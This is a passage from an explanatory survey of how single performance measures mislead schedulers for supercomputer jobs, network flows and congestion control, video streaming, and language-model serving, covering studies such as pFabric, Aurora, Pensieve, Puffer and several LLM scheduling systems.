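The choice of measure can also distort parts of a scheduler that are meant to be neutral. Backfilling depends on estimates of how long jobs will run, so researchers have built programs to predict running times. Goponenko and colleagues tested one that its developers had tuned to reduce bounded slowdown under the scheduler in the last column of the table. On four of the six logs, its predictions had larger squared errors than simply predicting the average running time for every job.

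The predictor nevertheless lowered bounded slowdown on five of the six logs, compared with using the time limits users had requested. When Goponenko and colleagues used the same predictions in their baseline scheduler, the priority-weighted measure got worse on every log, by between 44 and 1,838 per cent. They note that deliberately inaccurate predictions can improve bounded slowdown, because the errors push the schedule closer to shortest job first. Anyone who judged the predictor by bounded slowdown would therefore have mistaken its errors for accuracy.

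#### What to measure instead

Boëzennec and colleagues consider area-weighted response time a very relevant objective and want researchers to use it more. They also consider utilisation a good objective, despite some limitations. For some unusual cases, they would add the standard deviation of throughput, which measures how unevenly the machine completes work.

Goponenko and colleagues agree about area-weighted response time but reject utilisation for jobs that arrive over time. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. During a long backlog, a scheduler that packs jobs badly leaves computers idle that it could have used, which clearly lowers utilisation. But when the machine has capacity to spare and finishes everything anyway, utilisation over the whole log is nearly the same for good and bad schedulers. Both situations can occur within a week, so utilisation is more informative if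 the operator calculates it separately for busy periods.

### When users respond to the measure

All these comparisons replay a fixed list of jobs. On a working machine, users decide what to submit and how to describe it, and they can see which kinds of job get through quickly.

Users can respond by splitting their jobs. In the example with ten computers, the scheduler that minimised the mean ran one user's ten small jobs first, and the user with one large job waited an extra hour, though both needed the same amount of computing. The second user has a clear reason to cut the large job into ten. If everybody does this, nobody gains an advantage, and the scheduler has many more jobs to manage. Users can't split programs that need all their computers to exchange data while they run, so these programs stay at the back of the queue, even though supercomputers exist largely to run them.

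Splitting a job also lowers the average completion time. If each user had submitted one ten-computer job, the mean would have been 1.5 hours. With one of the jobs split into ten and run first, it is 1.09 hours, although the machine does the same work at the same times.

Area-weighted response time removes the reward for splitting a job across computers. It still changes when a job is cut into shorter pieces that run one after another, although Goponenko and colleagues state that it doesn't. Under their formula, a ten-hour job that starts immediately scores 10 hours. Two five-hour halves, submitted together and run back to back, score 7.5 hours, because the first half now counts as finished at hour 5. The user still waits until hour 10 for the whole result. Cutting the job doesn't move it up the queue, but it could make one month's figure look better than another's. Goponenko and colleagues'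 priority-weighted measure avoids this because it already treats each job as tiny pieces.

Users can also understate how long a job will take. If a scheduler runs the shortest job first and relies on users' estimates, an eight-hour job labelled as 30 minutes goes ahead of three one-hour jobs and delays each of them by eight hours. Overstating a job's length mostly delays that job, so it does less harm to other users.

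Many computing centres stop any job that exceeds its requested time, which discourages users from requesting too little. This gives users good reason to request more time than they need, so the requests become poor predictions. On logs from two large supercomputers, Curie and Blue Waters, Goponenko and colleagues found that the requested limits had squared errors eight to nine times as large as those from guessing the average every time. A user whose long program can save its progress can also request an hour, stop, and submit the rest as a new short job.

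Utilisation is easy to inflate because a processor running a pointless loop counts as busy. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) reports that a large search company gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee high utilisation, and soon found that users were adding infinite loops to their code. *Scheduling Beyond CPUs for HPC* defines node usage as the share of machine time spent on "useful job execution". Owners want to know this, but a scheduler has no way to distinguish useful loops from useless ones from the outside.

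Some users may stop submitting large jobs. Suppose a machine finishes 990 small jobs a month in an average of one hour each, and ten large ones in 200 hours each. The mean completion time is about three hours. If the owners of the large jobs take their work elsewhere, the mean falls to one hour without any change to the scheduler. Slowdown would also improve if the large jobs had been waiting much longer than their size explained, and so would the area-weighted figure. Utilisation would fall unless other work filled the space, so a fall could be a useful warning here. A simulation that replays last year's log would not show this effect, because the large jobs in the log arrive at their recorded times however long the scheduler delays them.

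### Is any single number safe to optimise?

Area-weighted response time is the strongest candidate among these measures if the worry is that large jobs will starve. But a scheduler can lower it by making small jobs wait longer. When Goponenko and colleagues served the largest jobs first and used small ones to fill the gaps, area-weighted response time fell by up to 17 per cent on five of the six logs and did not change on the sixth. Mean completion time rose by 26 to 298 per cent, and mean bounded slowdown rose to between 2 and 13 times its baseline value. The small jobs didn't starve, and their waits were still shorter in proportion to their area than those of large jobs. But the users who submitted them, who are the majority on many machines, would probably still complain.

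The priority-weighted measure is harder to improve by sacrificing one group. When running times were known exactly, none of the rules that Goponenko and colleagues tried did better on it than strict backfilling in order of arrival. This is partly by design, because the measure rewards good packing and respect for waiting time, which strict backfilling is also meant to achieve. The measure would be a poor guide for a centre that wants to give urgent work priority. It also treats each piece of a job as valuable as soon as the machine has done it, although most users need the whole result. Goponenko and colleagues admit that only a minority of current jobs have pieces that are useful on their own.

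If the weight given to long waits grows faster than *t*³, a few badly delayed jobs can dominate the score, so that shortening the other waits barely improves it. Goponenko and colleagues make a similar objection to using the maximum wait, which describes the treatment of only one job or a few.

*Decentralized Distributed Proximal Policy Optimization (DD-PPO) for High Performance Computing Scheduling* (2025) acknowledges that no single measure is the definitive standard for job scheduling. The evidence supports the stronger conclusion that no measure in this section is safe as the only objective for a scheduler that can choose the order of jobs. Under each one, the scheduler can make some users wait longer or sacrifice some aspect of the work with almost no effect on its score. On a machine bought for large jobs, area-weighted response time is a safer choice than mean completion time or bounded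 slowdown, provided the operator also monitors how long small jobs wait.

Using several measures can change the decision even when none of them is ideal. On the San Diego log, someone who looked only at bounded slowdown would choose the smallest-first rule, which improved it by 77 per cent. With all four measures, the rule in the last column looks much better. It lets short jobs fill the gaps while protecting whichever job is first in the queue, so it improved bounded slowdown by only 15 per cent, but no job could starve.

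## What happens when networks are optimised for speed?

A supercomputer has one scheduler with information about the whole queue, but on a network thousands of switches and senders make the decisions, each with information about only a small part of the traffic. The jobs on a network are flows. A flow is one transfer of data between two computers, such as a web page or a nightly backup. It finishes when the last of its data arrives, and network engineers call the time from start to finish the flow completion time.

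### Least data first

A web search sets off many small transfers inside a data centre, and the answer isn't ready until all or nearly all of them have finished. Alizadeh, Yang and colleagues (2013) explain in *pFabric* that these transfers could in theory finish in 10 to 20 microseconds but could take tens of milliseconds because they often queued behind large flows such as backups.

On a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, a 20-megabyte flow takes 16 milliseconds and a 10-kilobyte flow takes 8 microseconds. If the small flow waits for the large one, it takes about 2,000 times as long to finish. If the small flow goes first, the large one finishes 0.05 per cent later.

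pFabric approximates shortest remaining processing time (SRPT) scheduling. The sender labels every packet with the amount of data its flow still has to send, and each switch serves the flow with the least data left. When a switch's small buffer fills up, it drops a packet from the flow with the most data left, and the sender has to transmit it again.

Alizadeh and colleagues simulated a network of 144 computers, with flow sizes taken from two production data centres. They compared pFabric with TCP, the standard method for controlling internet traffic, and with DCTCP, a version of TCP for data centres. For flows of up to 100 kilobytes, pFabric's mean completion time was 2.5 to 4 times shorter than DCTCP's, and its 99th percentile was 3 to 4 times shorter.

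Flows of more than 10 megabytes also did well at most loads. The hardest case was web-search traffic at 80 per cent load, where these large flows took about as long on average as under ordinary TCP. They took about 30 per cent longer than under an idealised scheduler that wastes no capacity, mainly because dropped packets had already used capacity on part of their route.

TCP is the better baseline for judging harm to large flows, because the idealised scheduler also serves the smallest flows first. Compared with TCP, large flows lost little or nothing on average. This fits the earlier result about heavy-tailed job sizes, which Alizadeh and colleagues cite. But they report the 99th percentile only for small flows, so a few large ones could have waited far longer than the average suggests.

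#### When nobody knows the flow's size

Large flows were much more vulnerable to delay when the switches had no information about how much data was left. One version of pFabric gave priority to the flows that had sent the least so far. This worked fairly well on the data-mining traffic, where very large flows rarely overlapped, but broke down on the web-search traffic at high load. Each new large flow stopped the existing ones until it had sent as much as they had, and by then another might have arrived.

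PIAS, a later design, also favours short flows without knowing their sizes. According to *Latency and Throughput Optimization in Modern Networks* (2020), short flows usually finish while still in the first few high-priority queues, and longer flows drop to lower queues as they send more. The pFabric result is a reason to check how often large flows overlap before relying on such a rule.

Other designs try to speed up short flows without delaying long ones. *RepFlow* (2013) sends a second copy of each short flow and uses whichever copy finishes first. The paper reports that short flows finished 50 to 70 per cent faster than under TCP, with almost no effect on long flows. For long flows, Noormohammadpour, Srivastava and Raghavendra (2018), in *On Minimizing the Completion Times of Long Flows over Inter-Datacenter WAN*, choose routes between data centres to minimise the worst-case completion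 time of each arriving flow.

Operators can also change the goal without changing the switch. *Everything Matters in Programmable Packet Scheduling* (2023) tests one switch scheduler, PACKS, with two ways of ranking packets, one to minimise flow completion times and the other to enforce fairness. In simulation, PACKS came close to the best achievable result for both. In pFabric, an operator can set a size above which all flows have the same priority, so the very largest flows don't rank below other large ones.

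#### Fast flows and slow requests

Flow completion time is itself a proxy for how long people or programs wait for a result. In another pFabric simulation, one computer requested a 100-megabyte file stored in equal pieces on up to 50 others. The request finished only when every piece had arrived, and sending the whole file over that link takes at least 80 milliseconds.

The pieces of the file take about 41 milliseconds on average to finish if they arrive one after another, but they all finish near 80 if they share the link equally. pFabric sends them more or less one at a time, so its average was much better than DCTCP's. But with 50 senders, the whole request took 81.1 milliseconds under pFabric and almost 80 under DCTCP, so the better average did not get the complete file to the user any sooner.

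### Senders that cannot see each other

The public internet has no common system for ranking flows by size. Each sender sets its own transmission rate using rules called a congestion controller. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets queue at the slowest link on the route, and some get lost.

A sender's only information about a link comes from its own acknowledgements, which show how long packets took and which went missing. They don't show the link's capacity or how many other senders are using it. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2025), in *Contracts*, point out that a sender can't always distinguish one aggressive competitor from three ordinary ones, even though its fair share is a half in the first case and a quarter in the second.

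Traditional TCP deals with this indirectly. Each sender raises its rate in fixed steps and halves it when a packet is lost. Suppose two senders transmit at 80 and 20 packets per second when the link overflows. Both halve their rates, to 40 and 10, which cuts the gap from 60 to 30. They then speed up equally, so the gap stays at 30 until the next overflow halves it again. Under ideal conditions, the two rates end up equal.

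#### What Remy and Aurora optimise

Winstein and Balakrishnan (2013), in *TCP ex Machina*, replaced hand-written rules with a program called Remy. Given a description of the networks to expect and an objective, Remy searches in a simulator for a good set of rules. In the main form of the objective, each sender scores

log(throughput) − δ × log(delay)

where δ determines how much delay matters. Remy looks for the rules with the highest total score when all the senders use them.

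Aurora is a neural network that Jay and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward, given in *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. All three describe the sender's own traffic.

Suppose two Aurora senders share a link that carries 200 packets per second, with a latency of 50 milliseconds and no loss.

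| Split (packets per second) | A's reward | B's reward | Total reward | Total of log(throughput) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 950 | 950 | 1,900 | 9.21 |
| 180 and 20 | 1,750 | 150 | 1,900 | 8.19 |

The total reward is the same for any split, so even a designer who added up both rewards would have no reason to prefer equal shares. Remy's score uses the logarithm of each rate, which favours the equal split because doubling a small rate adds as much to the score as doubling a large one.

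B also gains nothing by sending faster. If it raises its rate from 20 to 30, the two senders exceed the link's capacity and about 4.8 per cent of packets are lost. B's throughput rises only to 28.6, which adds 86 points to its score, while the packet loss subtracts 95. A gains nothing by slowing down either, so the split of 180 to 20 can last indefinitely.

On faster links, the incentive can reverse. Once the buffer is full, a sender gains by transmitting faster whenever its competitor is sending more than 200 packets per second, because the extra throughput then outweighs the extra loss. This can be true for both senders at once, and each can keep raising its rate and leave the other worse off.

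Aurora does none of these calculations while it runs. It applies what it learned in training, where a single sender used a single link, according to *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024). The reward had no term for fairness and the simulator had no other senders competing for the link, so two of the failures described in the opening section occur together here.

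#### Measured shares

*Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) reports that when Aurora trained with two senders on a simulated network, their rates never settled. In *Fair-Aurora*, Mbrice and Liu (2026) trained their own copy of Aurora and ran it against CUBIC, the version of TCP that Linux uses by default. Over 50 simulated runs, Aurora averaged 3.03 megabits per second, more than nine times CUBIC's 0.32.

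Aurora took only part of that difference from CUBIC. On average, CUBIC lost 24 per cent of the throughput it had when alone on the same link, so it must already have been leaving much of the link unused. Random packet loss, which the simulator can add, would have this effect, because CUBIC slows down whenever it loses a packet. This was a student project with a simplified simulator, so its figures are a rough guide at best.

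When Mbrice and Liu paired two unmodified Auroras, the two senders shared more evenly. The pair scored 0.90 on a fairness index that is 1 for equal shares and 0.5 when one of two senders takes everything. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a split of about two to one. Mbrice and Liu suggest that their Aurora had learned to back off quickly when it met congestion, so both copies did so together.

An objective that favours equal shares does not guarantee them either. Agarwal and colleagues tested 13 working controllers from Pantheon, a public collection, with two to eight flows on one link. Seven of them shared the link unequally, including the trained neural network Indigo, a controller that Remy generated, and three versions of PCC, which adjusts its rate by trying small changes and keeping those that help. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the seven may share fairly on a narrower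 range of networks. Remy's rules, for instance, come from a search over the networks its designers described, and the test links may have been outside that range.

### Starvation without learning

Learned controllers made up much of the unfair group, but their training isn't necessarily the cause. In *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (2022), Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan showed that well-known hand-designed controllers can divide a link just as badly.

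Older versions of TCP fill the buffer until it overflows, which makes everyone's packets wait. A delay-based controller such as Vegas tries to keep delay low by holding only a few packets in the queue, perhaps four per flow. Four full-sized packets take 0.5 milliseconds to clear on a link of 96 megabits per second, and 0.05 milliseconds at 960 megabits per second. A sender that misjudges the queueing delay by 0.45 milliseconds can therefore misjudge its rate by a factor of ten.

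Delays on real networks vary by much more than that for reasons unrelated to queues. A Wi-Fi device may hold acknowledgements and send them in batches, or an operating system may be slow to run the program. Arun and colleagues proved that such variation can starve a flow completely. Their argument has three steps:

1. The controller keeps delay within a small range at every link speed. There is no limit to how many different speeds a link could have, but the range of delays is small, so some pair of very different speeds must produce almost the same delay. Say these are 10 and 100 megabits per second.
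2. Put two flows on one link of 110 megabits per second. Start one as if it had settled on the slow link and the other as if it had settled on the fast one.
3. Add a little unrelated delay to each flow, so that its packets take exactly as long as they would if it were alone on its original link. Each flow then behaves as it did there, and one stays at 10 while the other stays at 100.

The same argument works for any ratio, including a million to one. It needs the unrelated delay to vary by more than twice as much as the controller's own delay does once it has settled. The steadier a controller keeps its delay, the less variation it takes to starve a flow. Designers can have at most two of high throughput, a small and steady delay, and no starvation. Throughput doesn't have to be very high for this limit to apply, since the proof covers any controller that reliably uses even 1 per cent of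 the link.

The proof shows that bad patterns of delay exist, but not that they are common. Arun and colleagues therefore ran real implementations on an emulated 120 Mbit/s link, with two flows that differed in one respect.

| Controller | Difference between the flows | Slower flow (Mbit/s) | Faster flow (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copa | One packet arrived 1 ms early | 8.8 | 95 |
| BBR | Round trips of 40 and 80 ms | 8.3 | 107 |
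| PCC Vivace | One flow got acknowledgements only every 60 ms | 9.9 | 99.4 |
| PCC Allegro | One flow lost 2% of packets at random | 10.3 | 99.1 |

Engineers designed Copa and BBR by hand, and many popular websites use BBR. In the test of PCC Allegro, packet loss instead of delay caused the unfair sharing. Allegro can tolerate up to 5 per cent loss. Two flows that both lost 2 per cent shared the link fairly, and the sharing became unfair only when their loss rates differed.

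Traditional TCP was also unfair when one flow's acknowledgements arrived in batches, but less so. The faster flow had 2.7 times the throughput of the slower one under Reno and 3.2 times under CUBIC. This ratio is limited because a flow that takes nearly the whole link eventually overflows the buffer and must cut its rate, which gives the other flow time to recover. The newer controllers lost some of this protection in reducing delay.

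In *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (2022), Arun adds that the theorem would not cover a controller that limits delay without settling into so narrow a range, and that somebody might still design one. The network can also enforce sharing, for example through fair queueing, in which a switch serves the flows in turn. That would protect slow flows from aggressive ones whatever controllers they use, but operators would have to pay for it.

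### Training for fairness

Researchers had noticed the problem with learned controllers and started training them for fairness. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) blame poor sharing on a "mismatch" between what the controllers optimise and what their designers want. They also note that the usual training environments suit a single flow. Their controller, Astraea, trains with several flows at once and includes fairness in its objective.

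Agarwal and colleagues examined what Astraea had learned by feeding its neural network different conditions and recording when it kept its sending rate unchanged. Under the resulting rule, the rate falls almost linearly as delay rises and reaches zero at a fixed delay. Flows that measure the same delay should therefore settle at the same rate, as fairness requires.

The weakness is at the bottom of the line, where rates of 0.1 and 1 megabit per second correspond to almost the same delay. When Agarwal and colleagues ran four Astraea flows on a link of 10 megabits per second, ordinary timing noise in the emulator starved some of them. Making the rate proportional to 1/delay would avoid this, but it would lengthen delays for flows on slow links. Agarwal and colleagues think designers run into such problems by optimising delay without working out how that affects fairness.

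Han et al. (2025) also argue that controllers trained for fairness, including Astraea, do not share links fairly and efficiently in every kind of network. Decima had a similar problem when its training workload differed from the real one. Adding the missing goal to the reward helps only in conditions that the training covers.

#### What fairness costs

Part of the loss comes from the shape of the network, regardless of which controller is used. Suppose two links in a row can each carry one unit of traffic. One long flow crosses both links, and each link also has a short flow of its own. A system that maximises total throughput reaches 2 units by giving nothing to the long flow, which needs the most resources, because every unit it sends displaces one on each link. If all three flows get half a unit, the total is 1.5, a quarter less than the maximum.

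Optimising for speed can also increase delay. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the fairness of two hand-designed rules in the two-link example and their delay on one shared link.

| Rule | Long flow's rate, relative to a short flow's | Queueing delay when one flow becomes four |
|---|---|---|
| Rate proportional to 1/delay (Vegas) | 1/2 | 4 times as long |
| Rate proportional to 1/delay² (Swift) | 1/4 | 2 times as long |

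Swift keeps the queue shorter as more flows arrive, while Vegas treats the long flow better. Agarwal and colleagues prove that controllers face this trade-off if link delays add up along the route. Controllers can avoid it by using special signals from the network.

In Mbrice and Liu's experiments, quadrupling the penalty for lost packets made Aurora, a learned controller, back off sooner. Against CUBIC, Aurora's throughput fell from 3.03 to 2.35 megabits per second, but CUBIC's rose only from 0.32 to 0.45. Total throughput fell by 16 per cent, and most of the capacity that Aurora gave up went unused. However, the harm to CUBIC halved, from 24 to 12 per cent of the throughput it had alone.

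They also tried a direct penalty for taking more than a fair share:

new reward = old reward − λ × (throughput above the fair share)

A moderate penalty, with λ = 2, produced an average split of 2.3 to 1.3 megabits per second against an unmodified Aurora. Raising λ to 5 made the split much worse, at 3.1 to 0.4 in the penalised controller's favour. In these tests, the penalised controller had the link to itself for the first 50 steps. Mbrice and Liu suspect that the strongly penalised version had learned to build up a high rate before the penalty applied and then keep it. They trained each version only once, so the result could also be due to chance. Against CUBIC, the λ = 2 version was less fair than the original Aurora, with a split of 13 to one. None of the modified versions shared the link with an ordinary Aurora more fairly than a second ordinary Aurora did.

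A guarantee would be more reassuring than a good average over tests. In *FRCC*, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan present what they describe as the first congestion controller with a proven limit on unfairness when delay varies. How much this matters on the internet depends on how often flows compete for the same link, and recent work that the same researchers cite in *Contracts* suggests that they may rarely do so.

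### Video and the people watching it

All these experiments use a formula or a list of completion times in place of users. Video streaming is one of the few areas where researchers have also tested learned controllers on many real people.

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk at several quality levels. The player keeps a buffer of downloaded chunks. Before each download, a controller chooses the quality of the next chunk. Higher-quality chunks look better but take longer to download, and if the buffer runs out, the picture freezes.

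Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a neural network to make these choices. Its reward was a formula for the viewer's quality of experience:

quality of experience = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Here Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk *n*, the amount of data per second of video, and q converts it into a quality score. Tₙ is how long the picture froze while the chunk downloaded, and μ is the penalty per second of freezing. The last term penalises changes in quality between chunks. In the simplest version, q is the bitrate in megabits per second and μ is 4.3, so one second of freezing cancels out the quality score of one chunk at the top bitrate of 4.3 megabits per second.

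This objective is much broader than mean completion time because speed is only one part of it, but its weights still set the trade-off between picture quality and freezing for the viewer. Ten four-second chunks at a steady 1.85 megabits per second score 18.5. The same ten chunks at the top rate score 43, or 30.1 with three seconds of freezing. The formula therefore rates a sharper picture that freezes for three seconds in every 40 above a less sharp one that never freezes, and many people would surely disagree.

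In simulations and smaller tests on real networks, Mao and colleagues reported that Pensieve's average scores were 12 to 25 per cent higher than those of the best existing method.

#### The Puffer trial

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested Pensieve and several other controllers on Puffer, a free website they built for watching live television. The site randomly assigned each session to a controller without telling the viewer which one. Over about a year, it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 people.

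Pensieve no longer had a clear lead. Video froze slightly less with Pensieve than with a simple rule based mainly on how full the buffer is, but the average picture quality was lower. Yan and colleagues measured quality by comparing the compressed picture with the original, whereas Pensieve had been trained to raise the bitrate. Bitrate is only a proxy for how good a picture looks, because a still studio scene needs far less data to look good than a football match does. Controllers that aimed at picture quality achieved higher quality with the same amount of data.

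Fugu, the researchers' own design, performed best overall. It uses machine learning only to predict how long the next chunk will take to download, and a conventional controller chooses the quality. Fugu learned from Puffer's real traffic. A version that Yan and colleagues trained in an emulator performed very badly on the live site. The two versions had the same design and goal, so the emulator was evidently a poor substitute for the internet.

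A simulation can rank controllers only on the networks and viewers its designers included. The live trial could also measure how long real viewers chose to stay on the site, which no quality formula could have shown. Viewers assigned to Fugu stayed 5 to 9 per cent longer on average than those assigned to the other controllers. Almost all of the difference came from the longest few per cent of sessions, so most viewers stayed about as long whichever controller they had. Time on the site is also a proxy, since people leave a television on for many reasons, but none of the controllers had been trained to increase it.

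The trial also showed that a fair comparison needs a lot of data, because most streams never froze and a small number of bad connections accounted for much of the freezing. Yan and colleagues estimated that it takes about two years of video per controller to detect a 15 per cent difference reliably. Many published improvements are about that size but were measured in far shorter tests.

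## What is lost when language-model services are scheduled for speed?

A chatbot, like a video service, delivers its output while the user is looking at it. But its scheduler has to choose which requests to serve before the lengths of the answers are known.

### How a server handles requests

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a request reaches the front of the queue, the server processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer, a step called prefill. The model then produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding.

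Decoding a single answer uses little of a GPU's computing power, because the GPU spends most of the time reading from memory. Servers therefore decode many answers in a batch, adding one token to each answer at every step. When an answer ends, a waiting request can take its place. Prefill, the processing of a new request's prompt, needs much more computing, so adding a long prompt to a step delays the next token of every answer in the batch. Many servers split long prompts into chunks and spread them over several steps, which shortens the delays but makes the new request wait longer for its first token.

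The scheduler can count the tokens in a prompt, but it can't know the answer's length in advance, because an answer ends only when the model produces an end marker. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a log of conversations from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the median answer had 41 tokens and the 99th percentile was 694. Even the same prompt can produce answers of very different lengths. In *Beyond Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 20 times each on two models. For conversational prompts, the standard deviation of the answer's length was 10 to 47 per cent of the mean.

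Several measures describe the speed of an answer:

- Time to first token runs from a request's arrival to the first token of its answer, so it includes the queue and prefill.
- Time between tokens is the gap between one token and the next.
- Time per output token is the average of those gaps over an answer.
- Normalised latency is the completion time divided by the number of tokens in the answer.

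Providers set limits on some of these measures and track the share of requests that stay within them. Goodput is the number of requests per second that a server completes within those limits.

### What averages hide

Suppose the first token arrives after four seconds and another 100 tokens follow. The gaps between tokens are 20 milliseconds, except for one pause of two seconds. The average gap is about 40 milliseconds, or 25 tokens per second, roughly four times a typical reading speed. That average doesn't show the four-second wait or the two-second pause.

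Normalised latency divides a request's total time, including the initial wait, by the number of tokens in the answer. Agrawal and colleagues compare two requests that both wait ten seconds and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. Normalised latency is 1.02 seconds per token for a 10-token answer and 0.03 for a 1,000-token answer. Like slowdown, this measure makes a delay to a long job look small. When Agrawal and colleagues tested vLLM, a widely used open-source server, on summaries of scientific papers, 60 per cent of requests waited more than 25 seconds before processing began, but the wait barely showed in the graph of normalised latency.

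Rare pauses also affect many people, because a slow step delays every answer in the batch. If 1 per cent of steps are slow, and they occur independently, about 95 per cent of 300-token answers include at least one. *VelServe* (Datta, Khare and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a system with separate GPUs for prefill and decoding. Each step that admitted new requests to the decoding GPUs took 170 to 185 milliseconds. Under vLLM, every request kept its average gap between tokens within a 150-millisecond limit, but for most requests the 99th-percentile gap exceeded that limit.

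A percentile calculated over all users' gaps between tokens can hide a few very slow answers. If one user in 200 receives every token late and all the answers are equally long, only 0.5 per cent of gaps are late, so the 99th percentile still meets the limit.

#### Holding tokens back

A server can even improve these measures by delivering tokens later. In *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) stored finished tokens in a buffer and released them at a slower, steadier rate. The longest gaps between tokens became shorter and the time to first token did not change, but most tokens reached the user later, and users spent no less time waiting with nothing to read.

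*PolyServe* (2025) points out that a provider can hold tokens back and then release them all at once while still meeting a limit on the average gap between tokens. The user then sees a long stall even though the average is acceptable.

Wang and colleagues propose giving each token a deadline based on how fast the user reads. A user who reads six tokens per second takes about 1.7 seconds to read ten tokens, and so may not notice a one-second pause after them. After only two tokens, the same pause leaves the user with nothing to read for about two thirds of a second. The fluidity index in *Etalon* (2024) also uses deadlines.

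Deadlines like these suit people reading text, but they let a server work ahead and then pause. Datta and colleagues found pauses of up to a second under such a scheme. They prefer to limit the gaps between tokens, because any late token can delay a speech synthesiser or another program that uses each token as it arrives.

### Requests that are already late

Goodput avoids some of the problems with averages, since one very fast answer cannot make up for a slow one. But a request adds nothing to goodput once it has missed its time limit. Suppose a late request needs five more seconds of work, while five others need one second each and are still on time. Finishing the late request first cannot raise goodput and may make the others late. If new requests keep arriving, the policy that maximises goodput may never finish the late one.

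Wang and colleagues make this argument from the formula for goodput, without an experiment to show how often servers abandon requests. Their alternative gives credit for every token and subtracts a penalty for waiting:

benefit = number of tokens − α × f(user's waiting time)

Here α sets how much waiting matters, and f converts the waiting time into a penalty. A late answer can still be worth finishing. *SLO-Aware Scheduling for Large Language Model Inferences* (2025) repeats the criticism of goodput and instead divides the number of requests that meet their limits by the total latency of all requests. This discourages long delays after a missed limit, but it again favours short jobs, as minimising the mean does.

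It can be reasonable not to give late requests priority. *Beyond Greedy Chunking* (2026) notes that a scheduler that always serves the earliest deadline may block new requests by continuing to work on ones that have already missed their deadlines. *Scorpio* (2025) rejects requests that cannot meet their time limit for the first token, which it describes as a way to prevent starvation. A quick rejection is useful if another server can take the request, as *Scorpio* suggests, but otherwise the user waits only briefly and gets no answer.

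A less drastic option is to put late requests at the back of the queue but still serve them. *Cascade* (Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) does this, as do Datta and colleagues. It works when the rush ends soon. Under sustained load, requests at the back can wait a very long time, and some of the longest prompts in Datta and colleagues' tests reached the 300-second timeout.

#### A good total with failing groups

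The share of requests within their limits counts each request equally, so it can be high even when nearly all the long ones fail. Adnan and colleagues divide requests into six groups by prompt length and apply a fairness index, also used for network links, to the groups' success rates. If the longest 5 per cent of prompts, which make up two of the groups, all fail and everything else succeeds, the overall success rate is 95 per cent but the index is only 0.67. The index can't replace the success rate, because it would be 1 if every group failed equally often.

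Shortest-first scheduling can harm long requests even on a lightly loaded server. In tests reported in *Niyama* (2025), a scheduler that put short prompts first missed deadlines for long requests when fewer than two requests arrived per second. The other schedulers missed no deadlines at that load.

Cascade instead gives each request a time budget equal to the time allowed for its first token minus the predicted prefill time. Requests with little budget left generally go first, though short ones gain priority as the queue grows. Adnan and colleagues report that Cascade achieves 1.8 times the goodput of QoServe, a later version of Niyama, while keeping success rates similar across prompt lengths. They found that at high load, shortest-first and QoServe had gained goodput in ways that disadvantaged long prompts.

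### Short answers first

Schedulers can also predict how long each answer will be and serve the shortest first. *Efficient Interactive LLM Serving with Proxy Model-based Sequence Length Prediction* (2024) uses a small model to predict length. Later systems often predict only how answers rank by length, since shortest-first doesn't need exact lengths. *OUTLETS* (2026) reports that more accurate predictions generally lowered latency, but that once the predictor can reliably tell short requests from long ones, further accuracy may do little to speed up the slowest short requests.

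To test how much perfect predictions would help, Li and colleagues gave a scheduler based on shortest remaining processing time (SRPT) the true length of every answer. The scheduler stopped interrupting answers once they were 60 per cent complete, to avoid wasting work. Reasoning tasks made up 70 per cent of the requests, and the rest came from Azure logs. The table compares other schedulers with this one, and lower values are better.

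| Scheduler | Mean completion time | 99th percentile of completion time | Mean time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarathi, a common default | +12.3% | +7.6% | +49.9% |
| Shortest first, true lengths | +11.1% | −11.2% | +74.6% |
| UniBoost, no predictions | +19.1% | −35.1% | −52.1% |

Serving short answers first, with perfect knowledge of their lengths, reduced the mean completion time by about 11 per cent compared with Sarathi, the default, and also reduced the 99th percentile. Better tail performance was possible, but with a higher mean.

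UniBoost, designed by Li and colleagues, is based on the γ-Boost policy described earlier, but a request's boost depends on the prompt's length and the work done so far instead of the unknown total. A new request gets a large boost, which shrinks as its answer grows. UniBoost updates a request's priority only when its answer reaches certain lengths, each double the last, because interrupting an answer can require moving or recalculating its data in GPU memory. If the first of these lengths is 256 tokens, the priority of a request with a 10,000-token answer is updated at most six times.

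The gain went mostly to the very slowest requests, since the 95th percentile improved by only 1.1 per cent. UniBoost also increased the average time between tokens by 25 per cent. A chat user might accept slower text for an earlier start, but someone waiting for a complete computer program would probably prefer the lower mean completion time.

When GPU memory runs out, the server has to remove some unfinished answers and resume them later. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) reports that choosing which answers to remove by their predicted remaining length, rather than removing whichever used most memory, cut the 99th percentile of gaps between tokens by about 14 per cent. But this method also reduced throughput and raised the 99th percentile of requests' average gaps.

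#### Guards for long requests

Designers of these schedulers know about starvation. The early proxy-model paper mentions that designers could add ageing, which raises a request's priority as it waits. *Efficient LLM Scheduling by Learning to Rank* (2024) includes a guard against starvation in the scheduler, and *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) uses a threshold that operators can adjust.

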